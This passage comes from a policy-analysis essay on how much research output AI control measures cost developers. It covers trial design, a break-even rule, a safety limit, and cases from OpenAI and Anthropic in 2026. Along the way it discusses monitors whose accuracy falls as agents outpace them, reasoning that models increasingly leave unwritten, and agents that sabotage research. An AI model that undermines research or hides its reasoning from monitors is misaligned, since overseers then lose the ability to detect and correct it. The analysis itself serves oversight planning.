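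The developer could check the answer against another resource by asking separately about headcount. It could also ask about an ordinary nuisance whose effect on productivity is known, such as a slow file server, to find out how much respondents exaggerate. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work.

All of these trades are hypothetical, and METR suggests making them real by taking tools away from some respondents for a month. For safeguards, a developer could use a lottery in which each team names the largest share of computing it would give up for a lighter control, and the developer then draws a share at random. If the drawn share is lower than the team's answer, the team gives up the drawn share and gets the lighter control; otherwise nothing changes. Teams have no reason to exaggerate, since a team that names too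 high a share may have to give up more than the change is worth to it. The developer should offer only changes that it considers safe.

Without such discipline, survey answers can differ greatly from measured results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls and interviews, estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure for an earlier model a few months before. The company's measured progress had only about doubled in pace, though a company's progress is not the same as one person's productivity. Infobae adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort. Surveys are probably better for identifying which safeguard researchers think slows them most than for measuring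 R.

### Metrics for oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that companies could track as AI takes over more of their research. By oversight they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They mention that oversight could affect research productivity but set the question aside, so none of the metrics directly measures lost research. Several would still help to estimate it:

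| Metric | What it records | Use in estimating the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including review of AI work | Human time spent on checks | Misses mental effort and raises privacy concerns |
| Defects by level of review | Share of AI work with faults, their severity and when somebody found them | Later work that each level of review saves | People disagree about what a defect is |
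| Permission lists | Approval needed for each kind of action | Which work the rules restrict | Practice may differ from the written rule |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains by type of task and team | Whether safety teams gain less than others | Answers are subjective |
| Important decisions | AI's role in decisions such as launching large training runs, and who checked it | Where human checks are concentrated | Answers are subjective |

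Two further metrics concern the benefits of control: the number and severity of incidents in which AI systems tried to undermine research, and how often a company's oversight catches such behaviour in deliberate tests. A developer needs to measure these benefits as well as the lost productivity, because a safeguard that catches nothing isn't worth using even if it barely slows research.

Chan and colleagues consider permission lists, time tracking and the survey on important decisions the easiest places to start. The record of defects would take the most effort, but combined with time tracking it could show whether a heavier review saves more work than it takes. Suppose a ten-minute review leaves defects in 8% of experiments and a 40-minute review leaves them in 5%. For 100 experiments, the heavier review takes 50 extra hours and prevents three defects, or about 17 hours per defect. If a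 defect wastes 30 hours of later work of similar value, the heavier review increases output. If a defect wastes five hours, the heavier review reduces output. The comparison is fair only if the developer assigns experiments to the two levels of review at random. Reviewers usually spend longest on the work that worries them most, so without random assignment the most closely reviewed experiments may contain the most defects.

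### A worked trial

Suppose a developer runs a trial to test whether requiring human approval for every training run reduces its automated alignment researchers' output by at least 20%. In the stricter arm, a person must review the code and approve each run. In the less strict arm, an automated monitor reads the same code but stops a run only if it detects a serious danger.

The developer starts with a list of small alignment questions, such as whether a certain training method reduces sycophancy without making the model less willing to correct itself. Each question goes to two fresh copies of the same agent, one in each arm of the trial, with equal time and compute. A trial with people couldn't match the arms this closely, because a person who has answered a question can't forget the answer. The two copies must not share a forum or notes, and the people who handle approvals should not also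 do the grading.

Each agent works for 24 hours and writes a report. An editor removes timestamps, approval records and anything else that reveals which arm the report came from, and two experts then grade it independently. R is a ratio, so grades have to be proportional to usefulness. A report that scores 40 should be 80% as useful as one that scores 50. Graders could estimate how many hours of work the finding would save another team, counting an invalid finding as zero. The developer should also save the agents' results after six and 12 hours, because a long delay may not show in the final results if the search has levelled off by the end of the day.

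The number of runs depends on how the developer measures success. By the usual standards, a trial should have no more than a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of the chosen size. If p₁ is the success rate in the lighter arm and p₂ the rate in the heavier arm, and the arms have different tasks, each arm needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

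runs, where 7.84 comes from those two standards. If p₁ is 46%, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks, a 20% loss would reduce it to 36.8%, and detecting that takes about 446 runs per arm. The table gives the total for both arms under different assumptions:

| Measure of success | Tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 35% pass in the lighter arm | Different in each arm | 1,370 |
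| Pass or fail, 46% pass in the lighter arm | Different in each arm | 890 |
| Pass or fail, 46% pass in the lighter arm | Same in both arms | 540 |
| Usefulness, average 50 in the lighter arm | Different in each arm | 200 |
| Usefulness, average 50 in the lighter arm | Same in both arms | 80 |

The third row assumes that 30% of tasks pass in one arm and fail in the other. The last two rows assume a standard deviation of 25 points, and the last also assumes a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores for the same task. If a few findings are far more useful than the rest, the scores will vary more. Doubling the standard deviation would quadruple the number of runs needed.

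The smallest version of the trial has 40 tasks and 80 runs. At $4 an hour, the agents cost about $7,700, and their chips might add $4,000. If each grader spends two hours on a report, grading takes 320 hours and costs $48,000. Approvals in the heavier arm could take another 160 hours and cost $24,000, assuming 16 training runs per agent and 15 minutes for each approval. The total is about $84,000, most of it for human time. The 540-run version would cost nearly seven times as much.

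To keep the lighter arm safe, the developer can put both arms in the same closed environment, with small public models, no internet access and no credentials for other systems. The monitor runs in both arms and can stop either. It has a separate compute budget, so it doesn't reduce the compute available for research in either arm. After grading, the developer keeps all code, data and trained models from the lighter arm in quarantine until they pass the full review. If the monitor finds a serious problem, the whole trial stops.

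Because of these precautions, both arms work without the internet and the newest models, so the trial can't measure the productivity cost of those restrictions. It also leaves out projects that need the newest models, which may lose more productivity to human approval because fewer people are qualified to review them.

Even a clear result would give only an imprecise estimate of the loss. If the lighter arm averaged 50 points and the heavier arm 40 in the 80-run trial, the best estimate of R would be 0.8, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points, a loss of 6% to 34%. Halving that range would take four times as many runs.

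## When controlled automation stops being worth running

Once a developer has estimated R, it can ask how low R could fall before the agents should stop working. Two limits could end the work. At the break-even point, control measures reduce output so much that the developer would get as much from its best alternative. At the safety limit, no control measure within the developer's means keeps the risk acceptable, however much research the agents still produce.

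A developer that passes the break-even point can go back to a weaker model, hire more people or look for less burdensome checks, and taking a month to notice does little harm. If it passes the safety limit, however, it has to stop using the model at once, no matter how productive the model is.

### The break-even rule

Let U be the useful output that a model would produce in a year without control measures, and C the cost of reviewing its work. Let A be the yearly output of the best alternative, after its own controls and review costs. The model is worth running only if

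R × U − C > A

C is the research that the staff and money used for reviews would otherwise have produced. It excludes delays, blocked work and lost computing, which are already included in R.

Suppose a weaker model would produce two units of research a year without controls. It needs few checks, so R is 0.9 and it yields 1.8 units. A stronger model would produce three units without controls. If reviewing its work takes negligible effort, it needs an R above 1.8/3, or 0.6, to produce more than the weaker model. With the R of 0.56 from the example based on Anthropic's August runs, it yields 1.68 units, so the developer should use the weaker model even if the controls make the stronger one perfectly safe. If reviewing the stronger model's work takes up staff who would otherwise have produced 0.3 units, R has to exceed 0.7.

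A large enough gain in capability makes the stronger model worth running, even though the controls then remove more output. If its unrestricted output rises to six units a year, R only has to exceed 0.3. At an R of 0.56, the model produces 3.36 units, nearly twice as much as the weaker model. The controls reduce its output by 2.64 units a year, which is more than the weaker model produces in total.

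This assumes that the weaker model stays the same, but it probably won't, because today's weaker model is often last year's strongest. If the weaker model's unrestricted output also doubles, to four units, it yields 3.6 units with an R of 0.9, and the stronger model again needs an R above 0.6. The required R falls only if the stronger model's unrestricted output grows by a larger factor than the weaker model's.

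In informal polls of Anthropic's staff, the reported productivity gain doubled from one model to a later one. If the polls were right and the older model had an R of 0.9, the newer model would be worth running in place of the older one at any R above 0.45. The polls are very weak evidence, but they suggest that a developer could lose about half of a new model's output and still prefer it to the old one.

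### When people have to review everything

More capability doesn't help if a person has to approve every result and the reviewers have no spare time. Suppose one unit of research is 100 results, so the weaker model yields 180 a year. The developer trusts the stronger model less and requires people to review all of its results, but the reviewers only have time for 160 a year. The stronger model then yields 160 usable results a year, whether it could produce 300, 600 or 6,000.

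In this case, the stronger model's R is 1.6/U, where U is its unrestricted output. It needs an R above 1.8/U to beat the weaker model, so it stays below the break-even point however large U gets.

Thomas Kwa reasons similarly about researchers' use of coding agents, but notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Their disagreement matters here too, because human time is a hard limit only if nothing can replace it.

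The stronger model could make up for the limit on human review by producing better results. If each result is worth 20% more, 160 of them are worth as much as 192 from the weaker model, and the stronger model is ahead. But better results may also be harder to check. If each review takes 25% longer, people can review only 128 results, worth about as much as 154 from the weaker model.

The developer can also raise the limit by letting a trusted model settle the easier cases. If it settles four reviews in five, the same people can support 800 results a year instead of 160. How long human review limits output therefore depends largely on how much of the reviewing the developer is willing to hand over to the model.

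Some decisions will remain with people. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions are much less frequent than experiments, so they limit output less than requiring a person to approve each result. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions with less supervision. If it succeeds, people will have to decide whether to keep choosing the questions themselves and accept lower output.

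### Why the overhead may rise

Google DeepMind expects control measures to become more burdensome as models improve. OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits that expectation. Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their main reinforcement learning runs, but by August it monitored far more. It also began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which means more tests and more staff time to interpret the results.

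OpenAI had also tightened its controls in June, as its models approached the highest risk level for biology. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* presents the August restrictions as the same process applied to hacking. Each new dangerous ability can therefore add requirements to those already in force.

Checks may also become less informative. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes reading models' written reasoning as the company's main way to find out how its training generalises to new situations. This check takes fairly little effort, because the model writes down much of its thinking and another model can read it. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other agents, and they can do more without writing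 any reasoning down.

If an agent's written reasoning reveals less, a reviewer has to work out the agent's purpose from its code and results. If that took 30 minutes per method instead of 15, auditing all 160 methods would take 80 hours instead of 40 and cost $12,000 instead of $6,000, for the same research. Pachocki doesn't think the problem is necessarily insurmountable, and he hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that inspect its internal activity. But he expects "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

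A widening gap between agents and trusted models would make this worse. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises tests in which a monitor's accuracy at detecting unwanted activity depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A developer whose agents improve faster than its trusted models will have to accept more missed problems, more false alarms or more human review.

Faster progress can also increase the time lost to preparation, because new models arrive more often and each may need work on its controls before research can resume.

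### Why output may rise faster

Several things could hold the overhead down. Trusted models improve too, partly because researchers may come to trust a new model more after a year of using and studying it. A better trusted model makes fewer mistakes when it edits an agent's work and can settle more alerts without a person. Its price per task may also fall. METR's tests give no reason to expect monitoring to become less accurate if the gap between the agent and its monitor stays about the same.

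Security engineering is another part of the cost that AI may reduce. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, and thinks this will let its safeguards keep pace with capability. Moving hundreds of workloads to a new environment is well-specified and testable work, so agents should be good at it. But the developer has to trust whatever builds the security boundary. If people must inspect every change an agent makes to a security system, much of the work returns to them.

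Each team's share of the set-up work also shrinks when more teams use the same environment. An environment that takes 50 engineer-months to build works out to five engineer-months per team if ten research teams share it, and half an engineer-month if 100 do. Smaller developers benefit less, since they may need nearly the same environment for far fewer agents.

What matters for the break-even rule is how fast these costs grow compared with output. Suppose that for every hour of research, control measures add c hours of checking and waiting, so that R = 1/(1 + c). In the table, c is 0.1 for the first model, and each new model would produce 50% more than the last without controls:

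| Model | Output without controls | Output if c doubles with each model | Output if c grows 30% with each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 11.1 |

If c doubles with each new model, controlled output rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Model 4 keeps only 56% of its output under controls but is still well worth running. Model 6 would produce 50% more than model 5 if neither were controlled, but it produces less under controls, so the developer should stay with model 5. If c instead grows by 30% with each new model, every new model remains a clear improvement.

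Early experience is a poor guide to which case applies, because the overhead is still small for the first two models and the two columns hardly differ. Once c is much larger than 1, R × U is roughly U/c, and output rises only if U grows faster than c. A developer should therefore track how U and c change from one model to the next, since an overhead that is low today could still rise steeply.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

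The best public evidence on how quickly output is rising at a large AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. In the central statistical result, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less certain, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

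The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also learned that most of the acceleration came from people working with AI's help, and that AI made few contributions entirely on its own. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

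The estimate is relevant to the break-even point because Anthropic already restrains and monitors its models, so the doubled pace includes the effect of those measures. As of October 2026, the controls had evidently not stopped AI from speeding up the company's research considerably. But the estimate doesn't show how much faster the research would have gone without them, so R can't be determined from it.

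METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the rise in Anthropic's pace of progress allows a rough calculation of how much progress extra controls could take away before using AI stopped helping. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have been about 1.2 without AI, so controls that reduced overall progress by 40% would cancel the whole benefit. The figure is 18% if the pace rose to 1.3 and 53% if it rose to 3. According to Infobae, METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain.

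A 40% loss of overall progress would require a much larger loss of the agents' labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on both the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If training computing keeps growing at its old rate, faster efficiency gains alone have to double the overall pace. If efficiency accounted for 60% of the earlier growth, it would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is roughly 2. Cotra arrives at a similar figure, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

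Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, the rate at which efficiency improves grows with the square root of labour, so improving it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra suggests AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

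In the same model, a loss of labour slows progress by a smaller proportion. If controls cut effective labour by 44% but did not reduce experimental computing, the rate of efficiency gains would fall by only about 25%, since the square root of 0.56 is about 0.75. The overall pace would drop from 2 to about 1.6 times the old rate. If controls also cut experimental computing by 44%, the rate of efficiency gains would fall by 44%.

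These calculations concern capability research. A small alignment experiment that needs one chip for half an hour probably depends more on labour, so it would lose more from the same delay. Conceptual research uses almost no computing for experiments, and the scarce labour is often reviewers' time. METR's estimate shows that controlled AI can speed up research whose success is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence about research whose success is hard to measure.

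Faster progress also doesn't determine by itself whether output grows faster than overhead. In the table above, it only makes model 6 arrive sooner. If overhead grows by 30% per model, the developer reaches large gains sooner, but if it doubles with each model, the developer has less time to find lower-overhead controls before output starts to fall. thezvi quotes METR as finding no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress in the next 12 months, though METR wasn't confident in this because its view had changed several times as more data arrived.

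### Which limit comes first

A developer usually reaches the break-even point before the safety limit if each extra control measure keeps reducing the risk. If extra measures stop reducing the risk, the developer can reach the safety limit first, while the agents' research is still highly productive.

Suppose a developer will accept no more than one serious incident in 100 years. Each control measure stops 90% of the incidents that get past the others and keeps 80% of the output. A model that would cause one incident a year without controls needs two measures. R is then 0.64, and the stronger model in the earlier example yields 1.92 units, slightly more than the weaker model's 1.8. If the model would cause ten incidents a year, it needs three measures, which reduce R to 0.51 and output to 1.54. The developer can still make this model safe but has no reason to run it, because it is already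 past the break-even point and yields less than the weaker model.

The 90% figure holds only if each measure catches what the others miss. Two monitors that rely on the same written reasoning may miss the same incidents. Suppose every measure after the first stops only half of the remaining incidents. The model that would cause one incident a year then needs five measures, R falls to 0.33, and its unrestricted output has to exceed 5.5 units for it to be worth running. If the extra measures stop nothing, no number of them is enough, and the developer reaches the safety limit with R still at 0.8.

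OpenAI's pauses in 2026 reflected a safety limit more than a break-even point. Its agents were doing more work than ever, but the company stopped part of that work because it wasn't sure it could contain its newest models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to pause development once a model reached the critical level for hacking, and that this was the first time it had paused development over safety concerns. Some of the paused work resumed once it met stricter controls, so a safety limit can move as measures improve, and a pause doesn't have to mean giving up the model.

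Pachocki's essay suggests that the limit may soon matter more. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That judgement is mainly about training more capable models, which is riskier than running an existing one on small experiments in a closed sandbox. A company could reasonably stop training its next model while its current agents keep working on sycophancy.

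Other evidence is more reassuring about the models of mid-2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

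Such a threshold is useful because a company can measure its own pace of progress more easily than the chance of a catastrophe. But it is only indirectly connected to the safety limit. A company could double its pace while controlling its agents well, or stay below the threshold while controlling them badly. To find out how close it is to the safety limit, the company needs evidence about the controls themselves, such as how often they catch deliberate test cases.

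Research on small public models doesn't seem close to either the safety limit or the break-even point. The agents can work without the internet or valuable credentials, and a simple boundary covers thousands of actions. Research on a company's newest models will probably reach the safety limit first, because it gives the most capable agents the most sensitive access. Conceptual research could reach the break-even point without much danger, if experts spend longer checking the agents' arguments than they would writing their own.

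### Worth running for whom

A developer can decide that a control measure is not worth the lost output even when society would want to keep it, because the developer bears all of that loss but only part of any harm. If an agent sabotages the training of a widely used model, many of the victims will be customers and strangers.

In the following example, a serious incident would do 200 units of harm, of which the developer would bear 20. The first three columns of figures give each option's output, its yearly chance of a serious incident, and its value to the developer after subtracting the expected harm. The last two give its value to society, first if a unit of research is worth as much to society as to the developer, then if it is worth four times as much:

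| Option | Output | Chance of incident | Developer | Society | Society, research worth 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, no controls | 3.00 | 2% | 2.60 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| Stronger model, controls | 1.68 | 0.5% | 1.58 | 0.68 | 5.72 |
| Weaker model, controls | 1.80 | 0.1% | 1.78 | 1.60 | 7.00 |

The developer does best by running the stronger model without controls. If research is equally valuable to the developer and to society, that is the worst choice for society, and running the weaker model is the best. The rankings differ even though the facts about output and risk are the same.

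The last column shows why getting alignment results sooner can complicate the case for caution. A method that makes models more honest helps every company that adopts it, and it may prevent harm from systems already in use. If that makes research worth four times as much to society, the stronger model without controls has the higher value. The ranking reverses if an incident would do 400 units of harm instead of 200, because the stronger model's value then falls to 4.0 and the weaker one's to 6.8.

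Nobody knows the real values well enough to decide this way, and when a catastrophe is irreversible, a small error in its estimated probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A safety limit avoids this problem by ruling out any option whose risk is too high, whatever its output. The developer then applies the break-even rule to the remaining options. In the table, a limit of 1% a year excludes the stronger model without controls, and the weaker model is the better of the other two in every column.

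The limit also affects what a developer does when R is too low. At an R of 0.56, the team in the example could switch to the weaker model and gain 0.12 units, or remove the controls and gain 1.32. A manager who looks only at output will prefer to remove the controls. Staff have the most reason to complain about the measures that reduce output the most, but some of these may also prevent the most harm. Before removing a measure, a developer should compare the harm it prevents with the output lost to it, and consider whether another measure would prevent the same harm while reducing output less.

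### Competition

Competition makes it harder for a company to keep controls that greatly reduce output. A company that gives up 44% of its agents' output while its competitors give up nothing may fall behind in the market and lose customers and researchers. Society doesn't share this added loss, since another company gains most of what this one loses. The Next Web doubts that OpenAI's slowdown can last under commercial pressure.

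The companies' behaviour in 2026 shows the tension. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Neither company stopped development altogether. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR was conducting its assessment at the time and later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

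The call may still have been sincere. A company may want everyone to slow down but see little benefit in doing so alone. If it stops and its competitors continue, it gives up its influence over how the technology develops, and the world may be hardly any safer. Pachocki similarly says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But every company can make this argument, and if they all act on it, they go faster than any of them considers wise.

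Another argument for speed doesn't depend on profit. Pachocki considers defence the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Capable, well-behaved models could secure computer systems before hostile ones attack them, and the time to do so may be short. Kahn objects that this is circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't entirely circular if defenders can use models they already control well, but then it supports using existing models for defence more than it supports loosening the controls on the next one.

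Pressure from competitors may be weaker for alignment research than for products. A company loses little if a rival is first to publish a better way to reduce deception, and it can use the rival's method. But the agents that do alignment research often also work on capabilities, and both kinds of work share the same models, chips and security rules. A company that loosens its rules to ship a product sooner will probably loosen them for alignment research too.

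### Slowing down and common limits

A common limit removes much of the disadvantage a company faces when it restricts itself alone. If every company has to meet the same standard before it runs a model of a given capability, none gains an advantage by dropping its controls, and each can accept a lower R. Pachocki wants today's voluntary frameworks to become widely required safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

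Axios reports that all the leading AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among those who backed Amodei's call. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump opposed it. Without government support, companies would mostly have to rely on one another's promises, and they would have little reason to keep their own if they doubted their rivals would do the same.

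Outside evaluators could make the promises easier to check. McCandlish describes having evaluators work inside the company as part of Anthropic's commitment to pace its development, and cites METR's assessment to illustrate their value. METR also reviewed a non-public version of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL, found that the public version understated how fast the company was accelerating. An outside group can evidently correct a company's account of itself, but the report's redactions left other companies and governments with little of the evidence they would need before matching a slowdown.

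The form of the limit affects research output. A rule that lists particular measures, such as human approval of every training run, would make companies keep using them even after someone found an equally effective check that slowed research less. A rule that sets an acceptable level of risk would let them switch. A risk level is harder to enforce, because an auditor can easily see whether a person approved a run but has to do research to estimate a risk.

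Slowing down could also delay alignment research. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally, and that people could read models' reasoning only once reasoning models existed. A long halt might therefore postpone the discovery of better controls. A narrower slowdown would hold back new models while existing ones continued alignment research, which would give people time to study the current models and reduce the productivity lost to their controls.

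The amount of research lost to such a delay depends on the gap between the models. Suppose engineers need three months to raise the stronger model's R from 0.56 to 0.8, and the developer uses the weaker model in the meantime. If the stronger model's unrestricted output is three units a year, the developer loses nothing by waiting, because the weaker model produces more than the stronger one would have with its present controls. If the unrestricted output is six units, the developer loses about 0.39 units during the wait and then gains 1.44 a year from the higher R, so it recovers the loss in a little over three months. If the engineers need a year instead, recovery takes 13 months, and by then the developer may already have a newer model that needs controls of its own.
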